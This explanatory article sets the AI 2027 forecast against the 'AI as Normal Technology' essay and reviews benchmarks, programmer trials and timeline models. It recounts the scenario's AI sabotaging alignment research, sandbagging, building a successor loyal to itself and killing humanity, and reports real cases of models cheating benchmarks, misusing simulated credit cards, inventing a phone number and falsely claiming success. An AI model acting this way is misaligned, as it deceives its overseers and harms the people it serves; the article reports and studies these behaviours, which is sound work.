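# Normal-technology critiques of the AI 2027 scenario and the forecasters' replies

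## The scenario, its critics and their exchanges

AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, month by month as its AI systems learn to write software, then to do AI research, and then, by December 2027, to outperform people at every kind of mental work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material to make it readable.

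Two weeks later the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people able to steer it throughout. A symposium at the institute determined the essay's date, so the timing was a coincidence. But readers soon treated the two texts as opposing sides of one debate, and the two groups have been arguing, mostly amicably, ever since.

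A few terms come up often. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to test AI systems. An AI agent is a program that takes a goal, such as ordering a meal or changing a company's code, and carries out the steps itself. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The forecasters use "superintelligence" to mean an AI better than the best humans at every important cognitive task.

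### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story opens in mid-2025 with agents that bungle simple errands and struggle to attract users, while more specialized coding agents already save programmers hours of work. By the end of the year, OpenBrain is building datacenters for a training run of 10^28 arithmetic operations, compared with about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The company's main goal is an AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 it has one that makes its algorithms improve 50% faster.

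The scenario's whole plot depends on this figure. A research speed-up of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The figure already accounts for the time experiments take to run, but it covers only better algorithms, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate in the scenario. So when the speed-up reaches 10 in June 2027, overall AI progress is only about five times faster than normal.

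In AI 2027, AI surpasses humans at coding before it does at research. In March 2027 Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Research speeds up only fourfold, because somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill AI 2027 calls research taste, and the experiments still need computing power. OpenBrain therefore trains its AI on research problems too. By September its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies think at about fifty times human speed. The dates below are for the version in which OpenBrain keeps racing, and the speed-ups come from the summary of AI 2027.

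| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
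| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

Meanwhile China has stolen an earlier model, and its leading company is about two months behind. Then OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. When they add random noise to the system, it gets better at some alignment tasks, almost as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. A whistleblower leaks a memo about this in October 2027, and the story splits when a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model.

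In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain releases it to the public in 2028. America and China both set up special economic zones without the usual red tape and convert factories roughly as in the Second World War. By the end of the year they are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs strike a peace deal that benefits only the AIs. In mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

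The slowdown ending starts from the same crisis. The government pools the country's computing power, brings in outside researchers and has OpenBrain switch to a design whose reasoning people can read, which lets the researchers catch the AI's bad intentions as they form. The result is a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials. The committee happens to use its power fairly well and strikes a bargain with a weaker and still misaligned Chinese AI.

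The forecasters call the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation" and say their goal is predictive accuracy. The gentler ending is likewise their best guess at how humans might stay in control from that starting point, and they do not endorse many of the choices in it. The group later wrote a scenario that does recommend a course of action, which Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, to test a policy of great openness about AI research in both America and China. The dates in AI 2027 are also uncertain. Up to the end of 2026, the forecasters mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027, they thought a pace up to about five times slower or faster was plausible. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

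In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland described a trade-off. Vague statements about the future are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people a specific hypothesis to work with, even an improbable one. That seems a fair defence of writing in so much detail, even if most of it turns out wrong. Being off by a month would then do the forecast little harm, but automated coding arriving without speeding up AI research would undermine it much more.

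### Four stages from capability to effect

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor present the claim that AI is normal technology as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Electricity also counts as normal in this sense, so the word does not mean dull or harmless.

The essay centers on four stages that any technology has to go through before it changes society. Narayanan laid them out most plainly in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), a podcast debate with Kokotajlo. The first is invention, when researchers produce a model with new abilities. The second, which the essay calls innovation, is when companies build products that people can use. In the third, early users learn where the products help in their own work. The fourth and slowest is adaptation, when organizations, business models, laws and social norms change to fit.

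Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. In the third, for instance, OpenAI sends engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to fit AI advice about pesticides into how a farm is run. For the fourth, the two critics point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though better technology has long been available and the harm from the delay is obvious.

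Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conclude from this, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that many of the limits on an AI system's power are and should be outside the system, so the system cannot overcome them by improving its own technical design. These limits include regulation, the social harm of experimenting on people, and the unwritten knowledge inside organizations. Most of their case rests on this claim, which is partly a forecast that these limits will persist and partly, because of the "should be", advice to preserve some of them.

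If the two critics are right, AI's benefits and harms arrive when people deploy it, so the speed of invention matters much less than the forecasters think. Individuals, firms and governments would then have many chances to shape the result. When interest in their essay jumped after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, the critics told their new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. They wrote that their timelines are slow because AI's effects are slow, and do not depend on capabilities stalling. A breakthrough tomorrow should therefore not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

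This is consistent, but it makes the normal-technology view slow to test. Almost no news about what AI can do in a laboratory counts against the view, so a test has to come from what happens outside the laboratory, which takes years. The forecasters have made it far easier to prove them wrong on a known date.

### Two years of argument

The first exchange took place in November 2024, before either publication, when Kokotajlo and Narayanan appeared on the Undark podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* Kokotajlo outlined what became the plot of AI 2027. He expected automated research engineers within a few years, then AI with good research taste, then research at least ten times faster, and superintelligence probably less than a year after the engineers. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all economically valuable tasks, at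 50% by the end of 2027. Narayanan put it at no more than 1% by 2029 or 2030, and said one in a million would be perfectly reasonable to believe.

Narayanan agreed with Kokotajlo that AI might automate AI research. He saw a "nontrivial chance" of this within five or ten years, because he considered such research among the easiest things to automate. But he disagreed about the next step. He saw a huge gap between an automated AI researcher and an AI with the skills of thousands of other professions, with social barriers in the way.

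Lifland debated Kapoor on 6 May 2025, the month after both texts appeared, at an event held by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, reports that Lifland granted that the slow path was plausible but thought continued rapid progress was much more likely. Kapoor expected people to have a lasting role in checking what AI systems do, while Lifland expected AI systems to take over that work too after a brief transition. Kokotajlo also debated Kapoor separately.

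In the Bankless debate, released on 4 June, Kokotajlo asked Narayanan for a rival scenario, including where the world would start to diverge from AI 2027. Narayanan answered that 2027 would look more or less like 2025, and that any single story about later years would be just one of a very wide range of possibilities, because so much depends on human choices. He did suggest how the software industry might change. If AI can build large business programs with little human help, it may become silly to sell the same program to hundreds of companies, and software engineers may spend their time talking to a client about what the client needs.

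Kokotajlo replied that he too expected 2027 to look like 2025, because the scenario's main events happen inside the AI companies until 2028. The scenario does describe somewhat more visible change than that, with the hiring of new programmers nearly stopped by July 2027 and GDP "ballooning" by December. He also accepted that bottlenecks exist and that a superintelligence would have to work through them, but he thought about a year would be enough to reach a fully automated economy, whereas the normal-technology view implies decades.

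Alexander's long written answer, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, followed that summer. He disputed six of the critics' positions: that advanced AI will spread slowly; that AI progress has strict speed limits; that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible; that people can control AI safely without aligning it; that policymakers can give speculative risks lower priority; and that they need not prepare for distant risks. He named recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, as the biggest disagreement. He wrote that AI will enter this loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. He was puzzled that this was "something of a sideshow" in the critics' essay.

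In their guide, published on 9 September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer him point by point. They wrote that his reply "mostly talks past us" and that a detailed rebuttal would probably talk past him in turn. Their leading example was self-improvement. They had said little about it because they do not think it can remove obstacles outside the AI system, so they never considered it decisive. They offered moderated conversations instead of further essays, having held eight to ten in the past year.

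The complaint is partly fair, because Alexander did treat as central a question that the critics had set aside for a stated reason. Yet the first of his six sections is about how fast AI spreads, which is the critics' own subject. A reader might have liked an immediate answer to it, though the critics promised a fuller treatment later. In a footnote to the guide, the critics also admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. This suggests that Alexander picked a question that matters to both sides.

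Two months later, in November 2025, the two sides published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, had attended a workshop with Kapoor and Larsen that July, where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted the article, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it until all of them could sign it.

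The essay focuses on strong AGI, which it defines as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The forecasters accept that AI will broadly behave as a normal technology until then. When it automates one part of a job, another part becomes the bottleneck, and people move to that. The critics accept in return that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all, and that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. Both concessions are real, but the critics give up little with theirs, because they do not think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory and believe it would take a long feedback loop with the real world.

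By the middle of 2026 neither side had moved far in public. Kapoor and Kokotajlo appeared together on stage in San Francisco for the technology podcast Hard Fork (2026), in a recording released on 19 June. Kapoor still expected AI to diffuse through society like other technologies, and Kokotajlo still thought an unprecedented acceleration was imminent. Narayanan (2026) shifted his wording a little in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers that July. He called his framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, and urged his audience to take that possibility seriously. He added that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

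### The links in the chain

Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, sorts the obstacles sceptics cite into two groups. Some slow AI progress itself, such as a shortage of computing power. Others slow automation once capable AI exists, such as the time it takes to build a factory or change a regulation. Anyone who takes both seriously should expect a cycle that runs over decades, in which AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the result to get a little smarter again.

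The two sides also disagree about how the obstacles relate to one another. On the Undark podcast, Narayanan gave Kokotajlo's story a tiny probability because he treated it as a series of separate hurdles, each unlikely to be cleared on its own. Alexander thinks that clearing one makes the rest easier. In the AI Futures Project essay, a company that has superintelligence can use it against the remaining bottlenecks, for example to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. For him, the outcome depends mostly on whether AI research becomes self-accelerating, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think a company could get past that point and still have decades of work ahead.

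For the race ending to come about on anything like the scenario's schedule, all of the following have to hold:

1. AI systems that score well on coding benchmarks can also do real software work.
2. Their abilities keep growing fast enough to produce a superhuman coder within a few years.
3. Automated coding speeds up AI research, and each improvement brings the next one sooner.
4. AI systems can learn what they need without long, slow trial and error in the outside world.
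5. There is a level well above the best humans, across the tasks that matter, for AI to reach.
6. Companies, armies and governments put such AI to use within a year or two.
7. People give it enough power, or fail to stop it from taking enough, that they can no longer take control back.

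## Coding benchmarks and real software work

The chain of events in AI 2027 starts with coding, and much of the forecasters' evidence about coding ability comes from benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they do not measure what people think they measure. If so, a model could outscore every expert on the benchmarks and still be unable to do a software engineer's job.

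*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses law as its first example. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the essay argues that lawyers need many skills that a standardized computer test can hardly measure. The exam mostly rewards remembering and applying legal knowledge, which language models are good at. In slides with the same title, Narayanan said that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions.

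The two critics argue that tasks that are easy to test tend to be unlike the work that makes up a profession. It is easy to build a benchmark for sorting legal requests by area of law, because the answers are right or wrong. Preparing a court filing is harder to test because good lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating it would change the profession far more. The critics saw the same pattern in programming in early 2025, when AI excelled at self-contained problems but its effect on real software engineering was hard to measure and seemed modest.

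### From a coding test to a software job

SWE-bench, for years the best-known coding benchmark, gives a model the code of an open-source project and a problem reported in it. The model writes a change to the code, and its score is the share of problems for which the change passes a set of automatic tests. Several other conditions must also hold before an employer can replace an engineer with a model.

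Skill on coding benchmarks has to carry over to unfamiliar work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that if a task can be specified precisely enough for a benchmark, a model can also be optimized for it. AI companies now train models by rewarding success on tasks that increasingly resemble benchmark problems, and some software platforms are used for both training and benchmarking. Test problems often leak into the training data, and even when they stay secret, the training problems may closely resemble them.

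The model also has to find out what people want. In a benchmark, somebody has already described the problem and decided what counts as solving it. A customer who complains that the monthly report "looks wrong" has done neither, and the engineer may spend longer working out what the customer needs than writing the code. That often depends on context nobody has written down, such as why an odd-looking rule is in the program and which other department relies on it.

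The change then has to pass review. Automatic tests check whether a program behaves correctly in the cases their writer thought of, while a colleague also considers whether others can understand and maintain it. Kapoor's group discuss a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Carlini, who drafted the two sides' joint essay, built it with a team of Claude agents for about $20,000, and it could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Both sides can be right about the result, which enthusiasts saw as months of expert engineering done in days and critics saw as well short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce.

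Finally, rare errors matter more as the work gets longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a ten-step task without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and nobody catches them. If a check catches nine out of ten errors in time to fix them, the chance of finishing the hundred-step task correctly rises to about 90%.

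Such checks are much easier to get in some professions than in others, as Kapoor argued in June 2026 by comparing law and software. Programmers can run code to check it, whereas a contract may not be tested until a lawsuit years later. AI's unreliability therefore limits the size of the legal tasks it can take on.

This explains well why AI has advanced further in programming than in law, but it also weakens the critics' case at this step in the argument. The superhuman coder only has to write code, and the AI company running it has plenty of tests and people who know how to use them. The remaining worry is the parts of a programmer's work that no test covers.

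### The forecasters' list of gaps

In the joint essay in Asterisk, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accepted that there is an important gap between benchmark scores and usefulness, but they think it is smaller than the critics do. They regard two benchmarks, RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Both come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. RE-Bench is a small set of AI research problems, such as making a piece of training code run faster. HCAST is a broad set of mostly software tasks that METR timed skilled people doing.

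The group's own *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) relied heavily on RE-Bench because its problems resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies and because human experts had tried them too. The median expert scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best one. The forecast counts the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what its makers think the best human would average. It uses only five of the seven problems, leaving out one on which a model could succeed by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated and METR had not found a way to make it stop.

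Lifland and Jurkovic thought the first agents to saturate RE-Bench would still need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks, and so would not yet be superhuman coders. They listed what would still be missing and estimated how long each gap would take to close, in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also made estimates. The table gives each median, with the 80% interval in brackets. Each row builds on the rows above it.

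| Gap | What the AI has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, changing up to 10,000 lines of code | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Changes of more than 20,000 lines, in files totalling more than 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | The same with only a vague description and no tests provided | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
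| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Thirty times as many agents as human engineers, each working thirty times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other gaps | Whatever the forecasters have not thought of | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

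The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The calendar time would be shorter, because the forecast has AI speeding up research along the way.

The row on feedback loops comes closest to the critics' objection, and it relies on three rough estimates. Lifland first estimated that RE-Bench scores would fall back by 1 to 18 months of progress if the AI could no longer make many attempts and keep the best. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because very vague tasks are harder still, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI that can finish huge coding projects must already have learned to cope with some vagueness. He had a language model combine the ranges, which gave 0.8 to 45 months.

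Jurkovic looked at how much worse AI does on METR's "messier" tasks, which are closer to real work. For tasks under an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks in February 2025 was about the same as the rate models had passed on tidy tasks 15 months earlier. For longer tasks, the lag was only 7 months. The FutureSearch forecasters noticed that AI agents in METR's tests checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so about three times. They expected AI to have stopped checking so often by the time it reached the feedback milestone. They were more worried about AI having to work with colleagues whose goals are unclear and keep changing.

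The forecasters had therefore considered construct validity in some detail before the critics' essay appeared, and did not simply read a date off a benchmark. But their interval for this gap ran from under a month to nearly four years, which shows that they did not know much about it. The evidence behind the interval also came mostly from other benchmark tasks, which the critics would distrust for the same reasons. Lifland wrote that progress on easily checked tasks had consistently surprised him, while the real-world impact had been less than he would have expected. That sounds much like the critics' complaint, and it is a reason to lean towards FutureSearch's estimate, which is three times his.

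### Trials with working programmers

The critics' essay proposed a more direct test: give professionals an AI tool in realistic conditions and see how much it helps. Researchers call this an uplift study. In his slides, Narayanan matched four kinds of evidence to stages of a technology: benchmarks to models, uplift studies to products, surveys to early adoption, and economic statistics to society's final adaptation.

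METR published the best-known study of how much AI helps programmers in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average, supplied 246 tasks from those projects. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

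Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. The tasks took them 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). After finishing, they still believed AI had cut their working time by 20%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had the best RE-Bench score in the forecast, so the trial is an example of the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness in real work, though it may be an extreme one. These developers knew their code extremely well and worked to high standards, and an AI assistant helps such people less than it helps newcomers to a project. The trial also measured how well people work with AI rather than how well AI works alone.

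METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. However, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so METR thought the true benefit might be much larger and began changing the experiment's design.

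The reluctance is some evidence that the tools had become useful, but it is weaker than it looks because developers in the first trial also felt sure that AI was saving them time. Still, the two trials together make it hard to apply the 19% slowdown to AI after 2025. The finding that people judge their own productivity poorly has held up better.

In a footnote to the AI Futures Project essay, Alexander responded to "a recent study" which found that AI lowered programmers' productivity. He called the finding "hilarious if true" and said it only strengthened his argument, since people would adopt a useful AI even faster than a harmful one. This is a fair point about adoption, the subject of that passage, but it does not explain why models with good test scores slowed programmers down. Anyone who wants to infer real ability from test scores needs that explanation.

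### Saturated benchmarks

In a joint Asterisk essay in November 2025, the two sides agreed it was possible that by 2027 or 2028, AI would match or beat expert humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, including SWE-bench and RE-Bench. They thought this could be true even of ARC-AGI-3, and that a single system could do it without being tuned to each test separately.

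ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of the games, but the test was hard for AI when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, as it was designed to be.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 test setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In November, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) also reports the 100% score.

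The setups differ in what the model retains between requests. The standard one keeps only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses it when the conversation gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model had solved more than the first level in the official setup, but Sol solved all six when its reasoning was preserved.

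The prediction about ARC-AGI-3 seems to have come true early. The adapted setup gives no help with the games, and anyone using an agent for real work would let it remember what it had been doing. The standard score is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same rules. Sceptics usually raise construct validity to argue that benchmarks overstate ability, but the jump from 63% to nearly 100% with the same model shows how much a benchmark can understate it.

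Both camps made the prediction, so its success favours neither. They disagree about what saturated benchmarks imply for real work, and reports on the Astra models are mixed on this question. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by the ARC result but suspected that the model would have many problems with open-ended real tasks and do best where answers can be checked. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who expects AI to be transformative, found that GPT-6 Astra's successor solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thought it very good at producing what an AI grader would like. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they closely match what one would expect from a model trained on well-specified tasks.

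Benchmark makers have tried to get closer to real work. In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the shared code. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%. This suggests that passing review is much harder than passing tests, although Cognition meant the benchmark to be difficult and scores should rise.

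SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, was a selection of SWE-bench problems that human reviewers had checked. According to a September 2026 account by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said that February that the benchmark had lost its value for two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which made their scores too high, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which made scores too low. It was hard to tell which error was larger for a given model.

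### Watching agents do whole jobs

Kapoor and Narayanan's own alternative is what they and their colleagues call an open-world evaluation. Researchers give an AI agent one long, messy task in the real world, let it work for hours or weeks, and read the record of what it did. In their 2026 paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe five things that set such a test apart from a benchmark:

- The agent usually works with live websites, services or customers.
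- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
- There are few enough tasks for researchers to study each one closely.
- People may step in when something unrelated to the ability in question blocks the agent, such as a test to prove that it is human.
- The result is mainly an analysis of the agent's behaviour, and a single score matters less.

No item on the list is strictly required for an evaluation to count as open-world. Carlini's compiler counts, for instance, even though the agents worked in a closed environment.

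The purpose is to give early warning by finding the upper limit of what agents can do. Something an agent can do today with a large budget and some human help may soon be cheap and common, and institutions need time to prepare. Benchmarks are bad at finding this limit because nobody can afford to run a $20,000 task hundreds of times, or to have a person step in whenever a website blocks the agent.

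For their first test, Kapoor's team asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They cared more about the paperwork than the code. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's questionnaires and guide the app through review. They told the agent this was a test, reasoning that it could not fake success at such a task.

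The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app and submit it. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth time, the agent could not find login details it had already received, and solved the problem after asking for help. Writing and submitting the app cost $25. Repeatedly checking whether Apple had answered cost about $975 more, even though the agent noticed the expense and cut it, unprompted, from $35 an hour to $3.

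The records also showed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, which no pass-or-fail score would have caught. Apple's reviewers let this through, along with a sound switch in the app that did nothing and an advertising picture with obvious formatting errors.

The result counts against a strong version of the critics' argument, which implies that an agent that does well on benchmarks should still struggle with bureaucratic steps outside the code. This agent completed nearly all of them. But the app was deliberately simple, Apple raised no objections for the agent to answer, and the agent invented contact details, which would get a human engineer in trouble.

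It was also a single run. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are hard to repeat, cannot cleanly rank models and may make it hard to separate the agent's work from its helpers'. A success under good conditions shows how far an agent can get, but little about how often it would succeed on a typical day. This limitation matters particularly for the critics, because reliability is their main reason for expecting a long delay between capability and use.

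To make these tests more trustworthy, the paper recommends that researchers define what they are measuring, do trial runs first, monitor the agent as it works, record every human intervention, publish the logs and report the cost. Soon afterwards, in May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. About two days later, Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, used these standards to review the claim in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*.

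The reviewers found that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not said how many attempts it took to write or defined what counted as human help. In an earlier run the agents had appeared to cheat, so the team added safeguards and started again. Students often build toy operating systems as coursework, and many are online, but Google reported no check for copying. It did not release the prompt, code or logs, so outsiders could not check for themselves. The reviewers did credit Google for publishing the exact cost.

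They nonetheless conceded that Google's experiment adds to the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help, without getting stuck or confused. This is more than either side had expected. Six months earlier, the joint essay had described AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that could not operate on its own for long. The concession covers only some kinds of tasks, and building a well-described operating system is very different from handling a customer's vague request. Still, lasting through a long project was one ability that coding agents seemed to lack, and it is the largest gap in both Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates in the forecasters' table.

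Kapoor's group has also worked on ordinary benchmarks. For their Holistic Agent Leaderboard of October 2025, they ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with more than 20,000 runs, and used AI to search the records for odd behaviour. Some agents had looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the problem, and others had misused customers' credit cards in simulated flight bookings.

### A flight to Paris

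The joint essay in Asterisk also uses booking flights as its example of a simple task that AI might still get wrong. Its authors wrote that none of them would be that surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably handle "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website, though they expected it to score well on benchmark versions of such errands.

A footnote explains "reliably" by comparing a human travel agent with an AI. The human may choose a flight at an inconvenient hour but will not send the customer to London by accident. The AI might get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then claim that it had booked the flight. The forecasters think such flaws will plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer.

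Agents have clearly become better at such tasks. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, the model fills in online forms and makes an appointment at a vehicle licensing office. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. A task that takes an agent 40 minutes is probably harder than buying a plane ticket, so the score does not mean that one booking in four would go wrong.

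The essay's test, though, is about the worst cases, so neither a demonstration nor an average score can settle it. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a disastrous mistake in fewer than one booking in a hundred, a tester would need about 300 bookings in a row without any. For one in a thousand, it would take about 3,000. An agent that can make an appointment on a government website can presumably book a flight to Paris on most attempts, but that doesn't show that it is as dependable as a travel agent. The invented phone number in the App Store test was exactly the kind of error that the essay's test is about.

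A failure on this test would weaken the forecasters' case less than it might seem. An AI company can use a coding agent that sometimes makes serious mistakes, as long as its tests catch them and it can run the agent again. Trying again is harder for a traveler who has ended up at the wrong airport.

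## How the arrival date was calculated, criticized and revised

The superhuman coder is the first milestone in AI 2027, and all the later dates follow from it. Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* estimated when it would arrive by extending a trend that METR had published in March 2025. METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From 2024 to 2025 it had doubled every three and a half months, but that figure was based on only a few models.

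The forecast uses a stricter horizon than METR's headline figure, requiring the model to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%. In early 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%.

### Two ways to reach a date

In the simpler method, time-horizon extension, the forecaster first decides what horizon a superhuman coder would need. The forecaster then extends the trend to that point and adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough to run in large numbers. Next, the forecaster shortens the whole period because AI would speed up AI research along the way. A computer repeats the calculation many times with different inputs drawn from a range, and the spread of the results gives the probabilities.

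Of the two forecasters, Lifland chose a horizon of ten years, to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks, and Jurkovic chose a month and a half, as the forum writer titotal (2025) noted in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred the second method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. It then extends the horizon trend to a nearer target and adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps between a benchmark and a real job. Finally, it applies the same correction for faster research.

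With Lifland's inputs, the simpler method gave a median arrival date of August 2027 for a superhuman coder and about a 55% chance of one by the end of that year, according to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. His personal median was 2030, because he expected the model to have missed causes of delay. The FutureSearch forecasters' inputs gave a median of 2032.

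### Steady and accelerating growth

The choice of growth curve affects these dates as much as anything else in the forecast. Growth is exponential if the horizon doubles at a steady rate and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the last. Lifland told AXRP that he gave each of these a 45% chance, with a 10% chance that doublings would slow down.

In the accelerating case, the horizon's first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. The first *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months without reaching it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the horizon is infinite by the end.

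The table starts from 15 minutes, counts 2,000 working hours to a year and leaves out any help from AI.

| Horizon at 80% success | Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 23 | 18 |
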